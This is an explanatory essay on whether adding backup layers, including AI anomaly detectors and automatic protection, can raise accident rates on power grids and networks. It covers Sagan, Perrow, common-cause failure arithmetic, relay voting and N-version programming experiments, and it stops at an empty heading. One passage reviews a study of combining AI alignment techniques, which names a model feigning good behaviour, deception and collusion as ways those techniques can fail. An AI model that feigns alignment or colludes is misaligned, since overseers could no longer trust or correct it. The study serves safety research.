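# Redundancy as a source of accidents when AI backup layers are added to grids and networks

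## Redundancy and the argument that it can cause accidents

Redundancy, in engineering, means having more than one component, system or person able to do the same safety job. It is one of the main ways engineers make dangerous machinery dependable. A car with two separate brake circuits has redundancy, because either circuit can stop it. High-voltage power lines commonly have two protective relays for the same reason. Each relay measures the current and voltage on the line, and when the readings indicate a short circuit, it opens a circuit breaker to disconnect the line before the fault can wreck equipment or drag down the voltage nearby. The second relay has its own wiring, so the line still disconnects if the first relay has failed.

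Each relay is a layer, meaning one of several safeguards against the same kind of accident. Operators of power grids and computer networks have been adding layers for decades, most of which follow fixed rules. They have begun to add AI layers, which make decisions using a model trained on data. An AI layer may advise a person, raise alarms, disconnect equipment or take over control.

Since the 1980s, some social scientists have argued that adding a safeguard can sometimes cause more accidents, although people usually expect an extra layer to reduce them or at worst have no effect. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist who studied the safety and security of nuclear weapons, made the case most directly. Neither his examples nor the others in the literature he drew on and provoked involve machine learning, so it is an open question how much of the argument applies to AI layers.

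### The case for backups

Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes an example about car brakes from Jonathan Bendor's writing on redundancy in government. If each brake circuit fails one time in ten, independently of the others, two circuits both fail one time in a hundred, and three all fail one time in a thousand. Three circuits cost roughly three times as much as one and leave the driver without brakes a hundredth as often.

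The mathematician John von Neumann supplied the theory behind redundancy in 1956, while working out how to build a reliable computer from thousands of unreliable vacuum tubes. As the sociologist John Downer recounts in *When Failure is an Option* (2009), von Neumann proposed feeding the same information into several identical machines and accepting the result most of them produced, so that the whole could be more reliable than any of its parts.

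Martin Landau, a scholar of public administration, applied the case for redundancy to organisations. Landau (1969) opened *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* with an emergency landing he had lived through, in which the pilot used other features of the aircraft to compensate for a rudder problem. Landau concluded that an airliner is "a very redundant system" and argued that government offices should be more like it, against administrators who treated any overlap between offices as waste. *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022), a post on the military procurement blog Acquisition Talk, quotes his central claim that arithmetic increases in redundancy yield geometric increases in reliability. In the post's example of a system without redundancy, a process of 100 steps succeeds only 36.6% of the time, even though each step works 99% of the time.

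Another of Landau's arguments bears more closely on monitoring software. He wrote that an organisation stripped to the "absolutely minimal number of parts" could not detect its own errors. Acquisition Talk's *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021) quotes the passage. An organisation with one source of information has nothing to compare it against. Landau criticised the pursuit of efficiency for years, and *The Arrogance of Optimism*, which he wrote with Chisholm, called efficiency the most pernicious doctrine ever imposed on public administration.

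The high-reliability school, whose researchers studied how some organisations run hazardous technology with very few accidents, took up the same idea. Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts looked at flight operations on aircraft carriers in 1987. Downer reports that they named redundancy as a key strategy and were somewhat scornful of managers who would remove it for efficiency. Much of the redundancy in this tradition consists of people. On US Navy ships, for instance, members of the navigation team have overlapping knowledge and light enough workloads to check and help one another.

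All of these arguments depend on failures being independent, meaning that one part's failure does not make the next part's failure more likely. They also depend on being able to tell which part has failed.

### Perrow on complexity and tight coupling

The sociologist Charles Perrow made a different argument in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He thought that certain systems will have serious accidents however carefully people run them, because of how the parts fit together. He called the two properties that matter interactive complexity and tight coupling. In interactively complex systems, parts affect one another in ways nobody planned or can readily see. In tightly coupled systems, one event follows another too fast for people to intervene.

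A safeguard adds to interactive complexity because it always needs other parts to manage it. Downer describes how, when an airliner engine fails, an electronic supervisor has to sense the failure, cut the fuel, adjust the rudder and make up the missing thrust. Every one of those sensors and controls can itself fail. Engineers cannot solve this simply by backing up the supervisor, since two supervisors would need a third device to arbitrate between them, and so on without end. A 1993 report to the US aviation regulator conceded that some of these core mechanisms "just have to work correctly". Perrow suspected that the Space Shuttle had so much redundancy that even its designers could not predict its behaviour.

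The harm a mistake does depends on how tightly a system is coupled. When a relay disconnects a healthy line, which engineers call a false trip, the line's power shifts at once to neighbouring lines, and their relays respond to the new flows within a fraction of a second, before any operator can step in. The opposite error is a missed trip, in which the relay fails to disconnect a line that needed disconnecting. Adding a second relay that can trip the line by itself makes missed trips rarer but false trips more frequent. This trade-off is easy to accept in a loosely coupled system, where someone has an afternoon to notice and reverse a false alarm, but harder to judge on a heavily loaded grid.

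Perrow's theory is difficult to test because nobody has a good measure of complexity or coupling. Downer grants that engineers find coupling hard to quantify precisely. Perrow also saw value in backups, writing that two engines are better than one and four better than two. High-reliability researchers replied to his theory that trained people can absorb a good deal of complexity because they improvise. The crew of Apollo 13 rebuilt parts of their crippled spacecraft in flight, which no preset backup could have done. But people are poor at watching a stable system for a rare failure, and they get little practice at the intervention it would require.

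### Sagan's three routes to harm

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan tested the two schools against the record of American nuclear weapons. He found cases in which warning devices and backups had created danger. In one, a bomber circling the Thule radar as a second check crashed about seven miles from it. Arms Control Wonk's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2009) retells this case. Sagan made the argument general in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), published in the journal *Risk Analysis*. He wrote it in response to calls for more guards at American nuclear facilities after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and argued for three reasons that more guards might reduce security.

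One is common-mode failure, in which a single cause disables several layers at once. Sagan warns, in passages that Farnam Street reprints, that independence in design "is not necessarily independence in fact". In 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 exploded and the debris cut all three hydraulic systems, although each had its own pumps, power and fluid. In 1996 the guidance computer of the Ariane 5 rocket and its identical backup, running the same conventional software, failed on the same oversized number and shut down within a fraction of a second of each other.

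The difference between these two accidents matters to the claim that redundancy *causes* accidents. The second computer on Ariane 5 did no good, but the rocket would have been lost without it too, whereas an extra engine adds a new way of destroying the aircraft. Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, made roughly this distinction when he divided related failures into those that one part induces in another and those that an outside cause inflicts on all of them. He also thought that Sagan had overemphasised the pitfalls. An outside cause can cancel the benefit of a backup, but the backup raises the accident rate only if it adds a danger of its own.

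Downer uses a hypothetical aircraft to show how this can happen. Each engine fails on one flight in ten, one failed engine in ten explodes and destroys the aircraft, and the aircraft can fly on a single working engine. With two engines, the aircraft is lost on about 2.8% of flights. With four, it is lost on about 3.9%, almost always because of an explosion, since all four engines rarely fail on the same flight. Boeing reached the same conclusion about its 777, using far better engines and very different probabilities, and gave it two engines.

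Sagan's second reason is shirking, in which people check less carefully because someone or something else is also checking. He says reliability engineers had tended to miss this because the units in their calculations are mostly inanimate and unaware of each other, whereas guards and inspectors know they have colleagues. In *With safety and security, more can be less*, Don Norman (2004), who writes on the psychology of design, gives the example of NASA's Genesis probe, which crashed after more than 100 people had reviewed it, apparently because switches were installed upside down. Norman suspects that the number of reviewers was part of the reason. This is only a suspicion, and the crash doesn't show how many other errors the reviewers caught.

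Matthew Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, pointed out that adding guards can instead make each one more effective. Some guards at American nuclear plants said they would probably run from an attack because they were hopelessly outgunned. Having enough colleagues to stand a chance might well change that. A larger force can also keep two people present wherever a single traitor could do catastrophic damage.

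The remaining route to an accident is overcompensation, using the safety gained from a new layer to run faster or closer to the limits. Sagan's fullest example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in January 1986 after unusual cold had stiffened the two O-rings, a primary seal and its backup, in a joint of the booster rocket. The night before, four senior managers at Thiokol, which made the booster, had supported a delay. They changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them of the second ring. In Sagan's view, the managers' confidence in the backup led them to support a launch in conditions they would otherwise have avoided.

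The official inquiry instead stressed pressure to keep to the schedule. The sociologist Diane Vaughan blamed an engineering culture whose rules let officials accept a risky operation unless someone could prove it extremely unsafe. The managers' testimony about the second ring fits Sagan's account well, though they were explaining the disaster in hindsight. The case is also a common-mode failure, since the cold reached both rings, and overcompensation may have been fatal only because the backup was weaker than anyone had assumed.

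Norman added a fourth to Sagan's three, the "Dedicated Worker" problem. If a safeguard gets in the way of the job, the most conscientious employees will bypass it, for example by propping open a locked door with a waste basket or keeping a long password on a note within reach. The counterpart in a control room would be an operator who silences a monitor because its alarms keep interrupting the work.

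### Layers that advise and layers that act

Part of the disagreement may come from using one word for several arrangements. *Redundancy as a Strategy in Disaster Response Systems*, a study of three large wildfires, separates backup, cross-functionality, duplication and cross-checking, and finds that each helps in its own way. Three kinds of layer matter most on grids and networks:

- Anomaly detection is software that flags behaviour unlike what it has learned or what its designers have defined as normal. In its usual form it cross-checks and reports to a person.
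- Automatic protection means devices that disconnect equipment, or cut off some customers to save the rest (shedding load), by themselves when a measurement crosses a limit. The relays on the power line are of this kind.
- Backup controllers take over the running of a system when the main controller fails. They spend most of their time idle.

An idle backup can break without anyone noticing. American regulators raised this concern about the Boeing 737 in 1995. Its rudder control had a reserve part that the system rarely used, so a hidden fault could leave the aircraft one failure away from disaster for a long time. A backup controller also needs something to decide whether the main one has failed, which brings back the arbitration problem.

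Whether a layer advises or acts matters more for Sagan's argument. When an anomaly detector only sends an alarm, a mistaken output affects the grid only if a person acts on it, which limits the harm the software can cause directly. But shirking becomes a serious worry, because the person and the software are checking the same thing. An operator who used to scan the readings may start waiting for the alarm, and then nobody sees the events the software misses. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* summarises a reply to Sagan in which George Apostolakis doubted that extra guards count as redundancy, since one guard cannot necessarily perform the required function. The same doubt applies to a layer that only advises, because it can detect a short circuit but cannot clear one, and its value depends on the operator's attention.

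When a backup layer acts on its own, its errors have direct physical effects. A false trip takes a line out of service even if no operator was misled. Other automatic devices then respond to the changed conditions, which is the kind of interactive complexity Perrow described. Machines do not reduce their effort when they have backups, so shirking matters less here, except among the people who maintain and test them. Overcompensation probably matters more, because a planner deciding how heavily to load a line can count on a device that trips by itself, but can hardly count on an alarm in the same way.

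In practice, an advising layer becomes an acting one when an operator approves every recommendation without checking it. A network engineer can make the same change deliberately by letting a detector isolate a suspect machine without approval.

### When one more layer raises the accident rate

The dispute becomes testable with a little notation. Suppose dangerous events happen at a rate *d*, and the existing layers all miss a fraction *m* of them. The accident rate is *d* × *m*. Now add a layer. Let *s* be the share of those missed events that the new layer misses too, and *c* the rate of accidents that the new layer starts by itself. People may also change their behaviour, so write *d′* and *m′* for the new values of the other two. The layer raises the accident rate if

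*d′* × *m′* × *s* + *c* > *d* × *m*

Sagan's routes alter different terms. A shared outside cause moves *s* towards 1, as does Norman's dedicated worker who switches the layer off. If *s* reaches 1 and nothing else changes, the layer is useless and the accident rate stays the same. Induced failures and false trips raise *c*, shirking raises *m′*, and overcompensation raises *d′*. If the new layer catches half of what the others miss, shirking alone has to double the misses to cancel the benefit. But if shirking and overcompensation each add 50%, together they multiply the rate by 2.25, which is enough to cancel it.

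The argument is weakest on how large these changes really are. Bunn objected that no public data existed on the strength of the effects Sagan described, and that modest changes to the assumptions could remove the decline. He thought Sagan had given a warning but had not shown that more guards would do harm, and Sagan acknowledged this.

Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated the three routes in a guarded facility whose managers keep hiring guards until they feel secure. Common-mode failure, which he modelled as terrorists infiltrating the guard force, made security fall as the force grew, because the capacity to supervise guards stayed fixed. When supervision grew along with the force, security recovered. Neither shirking nor overcompensation by itself reversed the security gained from adding guards, although shirking made the infiltration problem worse.

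That seems to make two of Sagan's three routes less important, but it depends on Ghaffarzadegan's assumptions. In the model, a guard's effectiveness never drops below 55% of its original level, so hiring enough guards always makes the force stronger eventually. On the same figures, guards in a force 20% above normal size work at 70% effectiveness, which makes the force 16% weaker than one of normal size. For someone deciding whether to add a single layer, this early part of the curve matters most.

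Researchers can rarely measure the whole inequality directly, because the accidents are too infrequent. American regulators ask that safety-critical parts of an airliner fail no more than once in a billion hours, and Downer observes that no laboratory test can confirm such a figure. Researchers therefore have to estimate the terms one at a time, and some are hard to estimate even separately. Bunn proposed using the mock attacks that American nuclear sites already stage to see how performance varies with the size of the guard force. But he recognized that guards know when they are being tested and are then unlikely to shirk.

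## The arithmetic of adding one more layer

Nobody can yet put measured values into the inequality for a real control room, but we can calculate how large each term must be before it matters. The easiest to start with is *s*, the share of missed events that the new layer also misses, because engineers have estimated something close to it since the 1970s.

### Shared causes

If two relays each miss 1% of the short circuits they should clear, and they fail independently, as in Bendor's brake example, both will miss the same short circuit one time in 10,000. A third such relay would lower that to one in a million.

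Real relays have too much in common to fail independently. Rausand and Lundteigen's teaching slides on reliability, *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, distinguish the root cause of a joint failure from the coupling factor that spreads it. If a technician enters the wrong setting on two relays, the mistake is the root cause, and the coupling factor is that the same technician set both. Shared software, procedures or premises can also be coupling factors. In one example from the slides, two pressure sensors fail to register high pressure because solids have plugged the single connection they both read through.

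K. N. Fleming introduced the usual way of putting a number on this in 1975. His β, the common-cause fraction, is the share of a layer's failures that also disable its backups. Suppose β is 10%. A relay's 1% miss rate then has two parts, 0.1% from causes that hit both relays and 0.9% from causes of its own. Both relays miss an event if a shared cause strikes or if each happens to fail for its own reasons, so the joint miss rate is

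0.1% + (0.9% × 0.9%) ≈ 0.108%

That is nearly eleven times the 0.01% that independence would give. A third identical relay shrinks only the part in brackets:

0.1% + (0.9% × 0.9% × 0.9%) ≈ 0.100%

In the inequality, *s* is about 0.11 for the second relay, which catches about 89% of the events the first one misses. For the third relay, *s* is about 0.93, so it catches about 7% of the events the first two miss. Adding more relays cannot bring the joint rate below 0.1%.

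β matters more when the relays are more reliable. The shared part of the joint miss rate is β times one relay's miss rate, and the independent part is roughly that miss rate squared, so shared causes account for most joint misses once β exceeds the miss rate. If each relay misses 1% of events, a β of only 1% doubles the joint rate compared with independent relays. If each misses 0.1% of events, a β of 10% makes the joint rate a hundred times higher than for independent relays.

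Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat call the β-factor the de facto method and trace its popularity to IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems. According to Rausand and Lundteigen, the standard's 37-question checklist yields values of β between 0.5% and 5% for the computing part of a protection system, and between 1% and 10% for sensors and actuators, so the 10% above is at the pessimistic end. An older checklist by Humphreys, from 1987, gives values from 0.1% for an installation with the best marks in every respect to 30% for one with the worst. The scores rest on expert judgement, and Rausand and Lundteigen find those in the IEC checklist a bit arbitrary. The IEC questions cover matters such as physical separation, staff training and environmental testing. They would be hard to answer usefully for two anomaly detectors trained on the same year of sensor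 records, whose most obvious shared weakness is that neither has seen the kinds of event that didn't occur that year.

The β-factor model also covers relays that break unnoticed while idle. If hidden failures arrive at a rate λ and a technician tests the relay at intervals of τ, the chance that it is broken climbs from zero just after a test to about λτ just before the next one, and averages λτ/2. For a pair that protects the line as long as one relay works, Rausand and Lundteigen give the average chance of finding both broken as

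[(1 − β)λτ]²/3 + βλτ/2

The squared term covers separate failures, and the other term covers the shared cause. If λτ is 2%, so that a single relay is broken 1% of the time, the pair is out of action about 0.111% of the time. This is slightly worse than 0.108% because both relays are most likely to be broken on the same days, shortly before a test.

By the same formula, testing the existing pair of relays twice as often is both cheaper and more effective than adding a third. It lowers 0.111% to about 0.053%, whereas a third relay lowers it only to about 0.100%. More frequent testing helps only if the tests reveal the fault, and tests with routine inputs won't reveal a software fault that appears only with unusual ones.

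The β-factor calculation is probably too harsh on the third relay, since it assumes that every shared cause disables all the relays. A wrong setting might reach only two of the three. *Use of the PDS method for railway applications*, from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, therefore adds a correction that depends on how many units there are and how many must act. If half of the causes that disable two relays left the third working, the third relay would cut the joint miss rate to about 0.05%, a worthwhile gain but still far from one in a million. Hauge, Lundteigen and colleagues (2009), in *Reliability Prediction Method for Safety Instrumented Systems*, the handbook for the same method, warn that uncritical calculation can produce "highly unrealistic figures". They treat the results as a basis for comparing designs and do not claim to give the true failure rate.

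### Voting and false trips

Engineers who wire several relays together must choose whether they would rather risk missed trips or false ones. In a one-out-of-two arrangement, either relay can open the breaker. Two-out-of-two requires both to agree, and two-out-of-three requires any two of the three to agree. For illustration, assume that each relay misses 1% of the events it should act on, trips wrongly in 1% of the disturbances it should ignore, and makes errors independently of the others.

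| Arrangement | Missed trips | False trips |
|---|---|---|
| One relay | 1% | 1% |
| One-out-of-two | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Two-out-of-two | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Two-out-of-three | 0.03% | 0.03% |

A one-out-of-two pair misses an event only if both relays miss it, but it trips falsely if either one does. If each relay has a 1% chance of each kind of error, the pair's chance of a false trip is almost 2%. Requiring both relays to agree reverses this, so false trips become rarer but the chance of a miss rises to almost 2%. Making a single detector more sensitive involves a similar trade-off, since it catches fainter signs of trouble but also flags more harmless ones.

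Two-out-of-three seems to avoid the trade-off. Lundteigen and Rausand's *PFD formulas in IEC 61508* uses the general rule that a group needing *k* of its *n* members stops working at independent failure number *n* − *k* + 1. For two-out-of-three that is the second failure, as it is for a one-out-of-two pair, but three different pairs of relays can produce it, so the failure rate is about three times as high. False trips, however, fall by a factor of more than sixty compared with the one-out-of-two pair. The arrangement needs an extra relay and something to count the votes, which brings back the arbitration problem. Shared causes also make these figures worse. With a β of 10% for both kinds of error, two-out-of-three has a rate of about 0.12% for each, four times what the table shows but still far better than one relay.

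The effect of adding an AI layer to a line that already has two relays, either of which can open the breaker, therefore depends heavily on how an engineer connects it. Suppose that the new layer errs as often as the relays and shares 10% of its failures with them. If any two of the three devices must agree before the breaker opens, false trips would fall from about 1.9% to about 0.12%, but missed trips would rise slightly, from 0.108% to about 0.12%. If the AI layer must confirm every trip, false trips would fall about as much, but missed trips would rise to about 1%. The simplest connection lets the AI layer open the breaker by itself, which would cut missed trips from 0.108% to 0.100% but raise false trips from about 1.9% to about 2.8%. An AI layer may not have the error rates of a relay, and utilities' own records of missed and false trips are a better guide to relays than the round 1%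 assumed here.

### Alarms for rare events

Error rates per disturbance are of little use for judging a device that watches all the time. Suppose an anomaly detector checks a control system's data every second. There is one dangerous event a year, which it always detects, and it wrongly flags one normal second in a million. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so the detector raises about 32 false alarms and one true one. Only about 3% of its alarms are real, even though it classifies 99.9999% of normal seconds correctly.

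This detector already catches everything, so only a lower false-alarm rate would help. At one in ten million, it would raise about three false alarms a year, and roughly one alarm in four would be real. For half of the alarms to be real, the rate would have to fall to about one in 31.5 million. A network operator who ran the original detector on each of a thousand servers would receive about 86 false alarms a day.

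The calculation treats every second as a separate chance to err, which is unrealistic. A failing sensor might look odd for ten minutes, and an operator would regard those 600 flagged seconds as one alarm. If all the false flags came in ten-minute runs, a rate of one in a million seconds would produce one false alarm every 19 years. The true figure for a given detector could lie anywhere between these extremes, so a false-alarm rate per second means little unless the developers also report how the errors cluster.

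An operator who has investigated 32 alarms and found nothing may stop hurrying to the next one. This is a fairly sensible response to the detector's record, and it isn't quite shirking, because nobody else is doing the check. But an unanswered alarm catches nothing, so the detector's *s* moves towards 1 however good its software is.

### False trips against catches

If the detector opens a breaker instead of sounding an alarm, every mistake carries a physical risk. Suppose, for illustration, that a line has 0.1 dangerous events a year and its existing relays miss 1% of them, which leads to 0.001 accidents a year. A new layer that catches 90% of the missed events cuts that to 0.0001. But if the layer also trips the line falsely 0.5 times a year, and one false trip in 200 develops into an accident, it adds 0.0025 accidents a year. The total is then 0.0026 accidents a year, 2.6 times what it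 was before.

Write *f* for the number of false trips a year and *p* for the chance that one of them becomes an accident. If nobody's behaviour changes, the layer breaks even when

*f* × *p* = *d* × *m* × (1 − *s*)

The left side is the rate of accidents the layer starts (*c* in the original inequality), and the right side is the rate of accidents it prevents. In the example, the right side is 0.0009, so the layer would break even at 0.18 false trips a year, or one every five and a half years. Equivalently, a layer helps only if it makes fewer than 1/*p* false trips for each accident it prevents. In the example, the limit is 200, and the layer makes about 556.

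Since the right side can never exceed *d* × *m*, the better the existing protection, the fewer false trips a new layer can make and still reduce accidents. If the old relays missed 10% of dangerous events instead of 1%, the new layer would cut accidents by about two thirds, from 0.01 a year to 0.0035. With a 1% miss rate, the same device would more than double them. This may be the formula's most useful result for grid operators, who would often be adding an AI layer to lines that already have two good relays.

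If an engineer wired the one-second detector straight to a breaker, it would cause about 32 false trips a year. At one accident per 200 false trips, the detector alone would start an accident about every six years.

Two of the simplifications here could change the answer. First, the formula counts all accidents alike, but a short circuit that nobody clears may destroy a transformer, while a false trip may only black out a town for an hour. In the example, an accident from a missed event would have to do about 2.8 times as much damage as one from a false trip before the layer did more good than harm. Second, the formula treats *p* as a fixed property of the device, but it varies with conditions. Losing a line on a quiet night is usually harmless, but losing it on a hot afternoon, when its neighbours are nearly full, may not be. An average of one in 200 could include a few hours a year when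 the chance is far higher. Overcompensation leads to heavier loading, which raises *p* as well as *d*.

Changes in behaviour can cancel the benefit of some layers much more easily than others. If a layer catches half of missed events, shirking and overcompensation have to double the flow of those events to cancel its benefit. For a third identical relay with a β of 10%, an 8% increase is enough. A planner who loads the line slightly more heavily because it now has three relays could easily cancel the third relay's benefit.

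### Guards who rely on one another

*The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, by Sagan, uses a simple model of guards to quantify shirking, which Bunn restates and then alters. A guard working alone has a 75% chance of stopping the attack, and each added guard lowers every guard's chance by 15 percentage points. If *n* guards each have a chance *e* of success and fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ. Two guards at 60% each give a combined chance of 84%. Three at 45% give about 83%, and with six guards each one's chance falls to zero.

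Bunn kept the 15% but multiplied instead of subtracting, so each added guard reduces the others to 85% of their previous effectiveness, and he also tried 95%. The chance of stopping the attack varies with the number of guards as follows.

| Guards | Sagan: subtract 15 points | Bunn: multiply by 0.85 | Bunn: multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
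| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

With the 0.85 multiplier, the curve peaks at about 92% with five guards, then falls slowly to about 70% at fifteen. Bunn thought multiplication more plausible because many sites employ large guard forces, and the people who run them evidently don't believe that a handful of guards is useless. This is weak support, because Sagan's complaint was that such people misjudge the effect of adding guards. Bunn also drew a curve on which each guard becomes more effective as the force grows, up to ten guards. He objected that nobody has measured the real curve, which is as much a problem for his own versions as for Sagan's.

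The second guard helps in every curve. If two checkers err independently and each misses a fraction *m′*, they do better than one who misses *m* as long as *m′* is below the square root of *m*. Each guard's miss rate would have to rise from 25% to more than 50% before adding the second guard did harm. For a careful checker who misses 1%, the rate would have to rise above 10%. The margin is smaller if both checkers are looking at the same misleading screen.

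Sagan and Bunn both assumed a level of shirking, whereas Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, derived it from incentives. In Cheng's model, each team member can miss fewer errors by working harder, everyone is punished if an error gets through, and each person weighs the effort against the punishment. Cheng proves that individuals always check less as the team grows. The team as a whole improves only if the marginal cost of checking rises steeply enough as a checker misses less, which means its elasticity with respect to the individual miss rate must be greater than 1.

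If each halving of a checker's misses takes the same extra effort, the elasticity is exactly 1 and the team performs the same however many people check. If one person misses 1%, two will miss 10% each, which is still 1% together. If each halving instead doubles the effort required, two people miss about 4.6% each and 0.2% together, so the second person helps. If the effort required rises more slowly than in the first case, adding people makes the team worse. Cheng's result shows that people can rationally cancel out a backup, but not that they usually do, because the paper doesn't estimate how much effort vigilance takes.

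Only the operator's side of Cheng's model applies to an operator working with an AI layer. With the same effort per halving of the miss rate, an operator who missed 1% of events alone and now works beside software that misses 10% will relax until their own miss rate is also 10%, so the pair still misses 1%. An operator who wrongly believes that the software misses only 1% will stop checking altogether, and the pair will miss 10%, ten times as many as the operator missed alone.

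Ghaffarzadegan's simulation of hiring managers supports two of Sagan's three routes by his own count, common-mode failure and shirking, although shirking alone only wasted guards. In the equations of the conference version, the common-mode result depends heavily on an assumed curve relating the number of guards to the chance that each is an infiltrator. That chance is 0.05% with ten guards, the most the supervisors can handle, and 1% with twelve. Infiltrators also make the attackers stronger, so the twelve guards face a threat that would take 22 to match, and managers respond by hiring more. Ghaffarzadegan chose the curve without data, and a gentler one might not have produced the decline in security.

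Overcompensation had a slower effect in the simulation. Managers in the model open new facilities whenever security seems adequate, so the need for guards keeps growing until infiltration can make the system collapse. Starting with weaker terrorists only delayed this. The counterpart on a grid would be a planner who responds to every improvement in protection by loading the grid more heavily, which soon narrows the margin again.

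### Hard inputs and different designs

The usual answer to a high β is diversity, or building layers differently so that one cause is less likely to defeat them all. In *Unpacking the various meanings of redundancy*, a paper on military planning, Blanken and Lepore (2012) reserve the term "true redundancy" for identical units doing the same job. They call it "mission overlap" when different units can each do the job, as with American bombers, submarines and land-based missiles. Each of these three forces was meant to be enough to devastate the Soviet Union.

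With software, it was tempting to think that separate teams would produce separate mistakes. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee showed in 1985 why they need not. They imagined many teams writing a program to the same specification without any contact. For each possible input *x*, let θ(*x*) be the chance that a randomly chosen team's program fails on it. The average of θ over all inputs is the ordinary failure rate of one program. Two programs by different teams both fail on *x* with chance θ(*x*)², so their joint failure rate is the average of θ², which equals

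(average of θ)² + (variance of θ)

If two separately written programs failed independently, the chance of both failing on the same input would be the square of their average failure probability. The actual chance is higher by the variance in difficulty across inputs, which is zero only when every input is equally hard. In any realistic case, the programs therefore fail together more often than independence predicts, even if no team ever saw another's work.

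Suppose that no program fails on 90% of inputs, and that each program independently has a 10% chance of failing on any of the rest. One program then fails on 1% of inputs. Two fail together on 10% × 10% × 10%, or 0.1%, about the same as two relays with a β of 10%. A third program cuts the joint rate to 0.01%, whereas the third relay added almost nothing. If instead 1% of inputs defeat every program and the rest defeat none, each program still fails 1% of the time, but even a second program adds no protection. The joint failure rate of two layers is therefore not enough to predict how much a third would help.

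Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model in 1989 to programs developed by different methods, where an input that is hard for one method may be easy for another. Their version replaces the variance with a covariance between the two kinds of difficulty, which can be negative. If the hard tenth of inputs for one method does not overlap with the hard tenth for the other, the two programs never fail together, which is better than independence.

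This is the best theoretical reason for pairing a trained model with a conventional relay. The relay may miss a fault that draws too little current to cross its limit, and the model may fail on an event unlike anything in its training data. If each handles the other's hard cases easily, the pair could far outperform two relays. Experimenters have tested whether hard cases overlap in practice by measuring how often separately built programs and models fail on the same inputs. However, Rausand and Lundteigen note that some industries avoid diversity because different equipment adds complexity and invites maintenance mistakes. In terms of the inequality, those industries fear that lowering *s* will raise *c*.

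*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2026) applies the same reasoning to AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems behave as people intend. Companies and researchers increasingly propose combining several alignment techniques, hoping that one will work where another fails. Dung and Mai point out that ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together one time in ten billion if their failures were independent, and 10% of the time if they were perfectly correlated. The true figure is presumably in between, but not necessarily close to the independent one. With a β of 10%, all ten would fail together about 1% of the time, a hundred million times as often as if they were independent.

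Dung and Mai had no failure data, so they listed seven techniques and seven conditions under which a technique might fail, and judged which conditions threaten each technique. Training on human ratings, training on ratings by another AI model, and training a strong model on labels from a weaker one shared five of the seven conditions. All three are vulnerable, for example, if a model learns early on to feign good behaviour, or if checking an answer is about as hard as producing it. Stacking these three would be rather like adding identical relays. A more promising pair was debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, and representation engineering, which identifies and alters the internal patterns behind a model's behaviour. They judged that this pair shares only one clear weakness, which is that training may carry over to new situations in dangerous ways.

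Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. A cross in their table marks a technique as exposed to a condition, but does not show how likely the condition is or how often the technique would fail under it, so counting shared crosses cannot produce a β. Their judgements are also open to dispute. According to the table, iterated amplification, in which people split hard tasks into parts for weaker AI systems, has no special vulnerability to deception or collusion, but the accompanying text lists both as possible problems for it.

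The same exercise ought to be easier on a grid, because an engineer can trace what each layer physically depends on. If a relay and an anomaly detector read the same voltage transformer, a fault in the transformer will make both go wrong, however different their software is. A detector with separate sensors avoids that problem, but it may still share a clock signal, a communications link or a maintenance crew with the relay.

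## Experiments on whether backups and checkers fail independently

Even after tracing everything a relay and an anomaly detector physically share, an engineer has to run both on the same inputs to find out how often they miss the same event. Software engineers began running such tests on ordinary programs in the 1980s, and researchers have recently run them on AI models. Psychologists have similarly tested whether someone with a partner watches a machine as carefully as someone alone. None of these experiments took place on a power grid or a working network, so their results are only a rough guide to how large *s* and *m′* might be there.

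### Twenty-seven programs for one job

In the mid-1980s, some engineers hoped to make software reliable through N-version programming, in which separate teams write their own versions of a program and the system follows the majority output. Airbus already used two different programs in the A310's flap controls. Knight and Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

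Knight and Leveson had students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, write 27 programs from one specification. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to read simulated radar echoes, check fifteen conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each also had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program so that the tests would not filter out faults the programs shared. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs, and counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 outputs differed from those of a heavily tested reference program.

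Six of the programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two on which eight failed. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such inputs, according to *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on the software engineering blog Shape of Code. Knight and Leveson's test statistic was 100.51, and any value above 2.33 was enough to reject independence with 99% confidence.

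Their tables also allow a rough comparison with β. On average, a second program picked at random failed on about 1.8% of the inputs that made the first one fail. That is far more than the roughly 0.05% expected if the programs failed independently, but well inside the range that the IEC 61508 checklist gives for the computing part of a protection system.

Some pairs did far worse than the average suggests. Version 8, from Virginia, failed 323 times, and version 20, from Irvine, failed on every one of those inputs, so it would have been useless as a backup for version 8. Many other pairs never failed on the same input. An engineer who knew only that strangers at different universities had written two programs could not have told whether they would fail together.

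Many of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is mathematically correct but goes wrong when a computer rounds the numbers. Others forgot one of the two ways three points can lie on a line. Roughly half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everybody, as Eckhardt and Lee's model assumes. They also suggested that compilers and ordinary testing may catch one-off slips, so the surviving faults are disproportionately shared. If that is right, testing each layer thoroughly makes it more reliable but raises β.

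### The argument over the result

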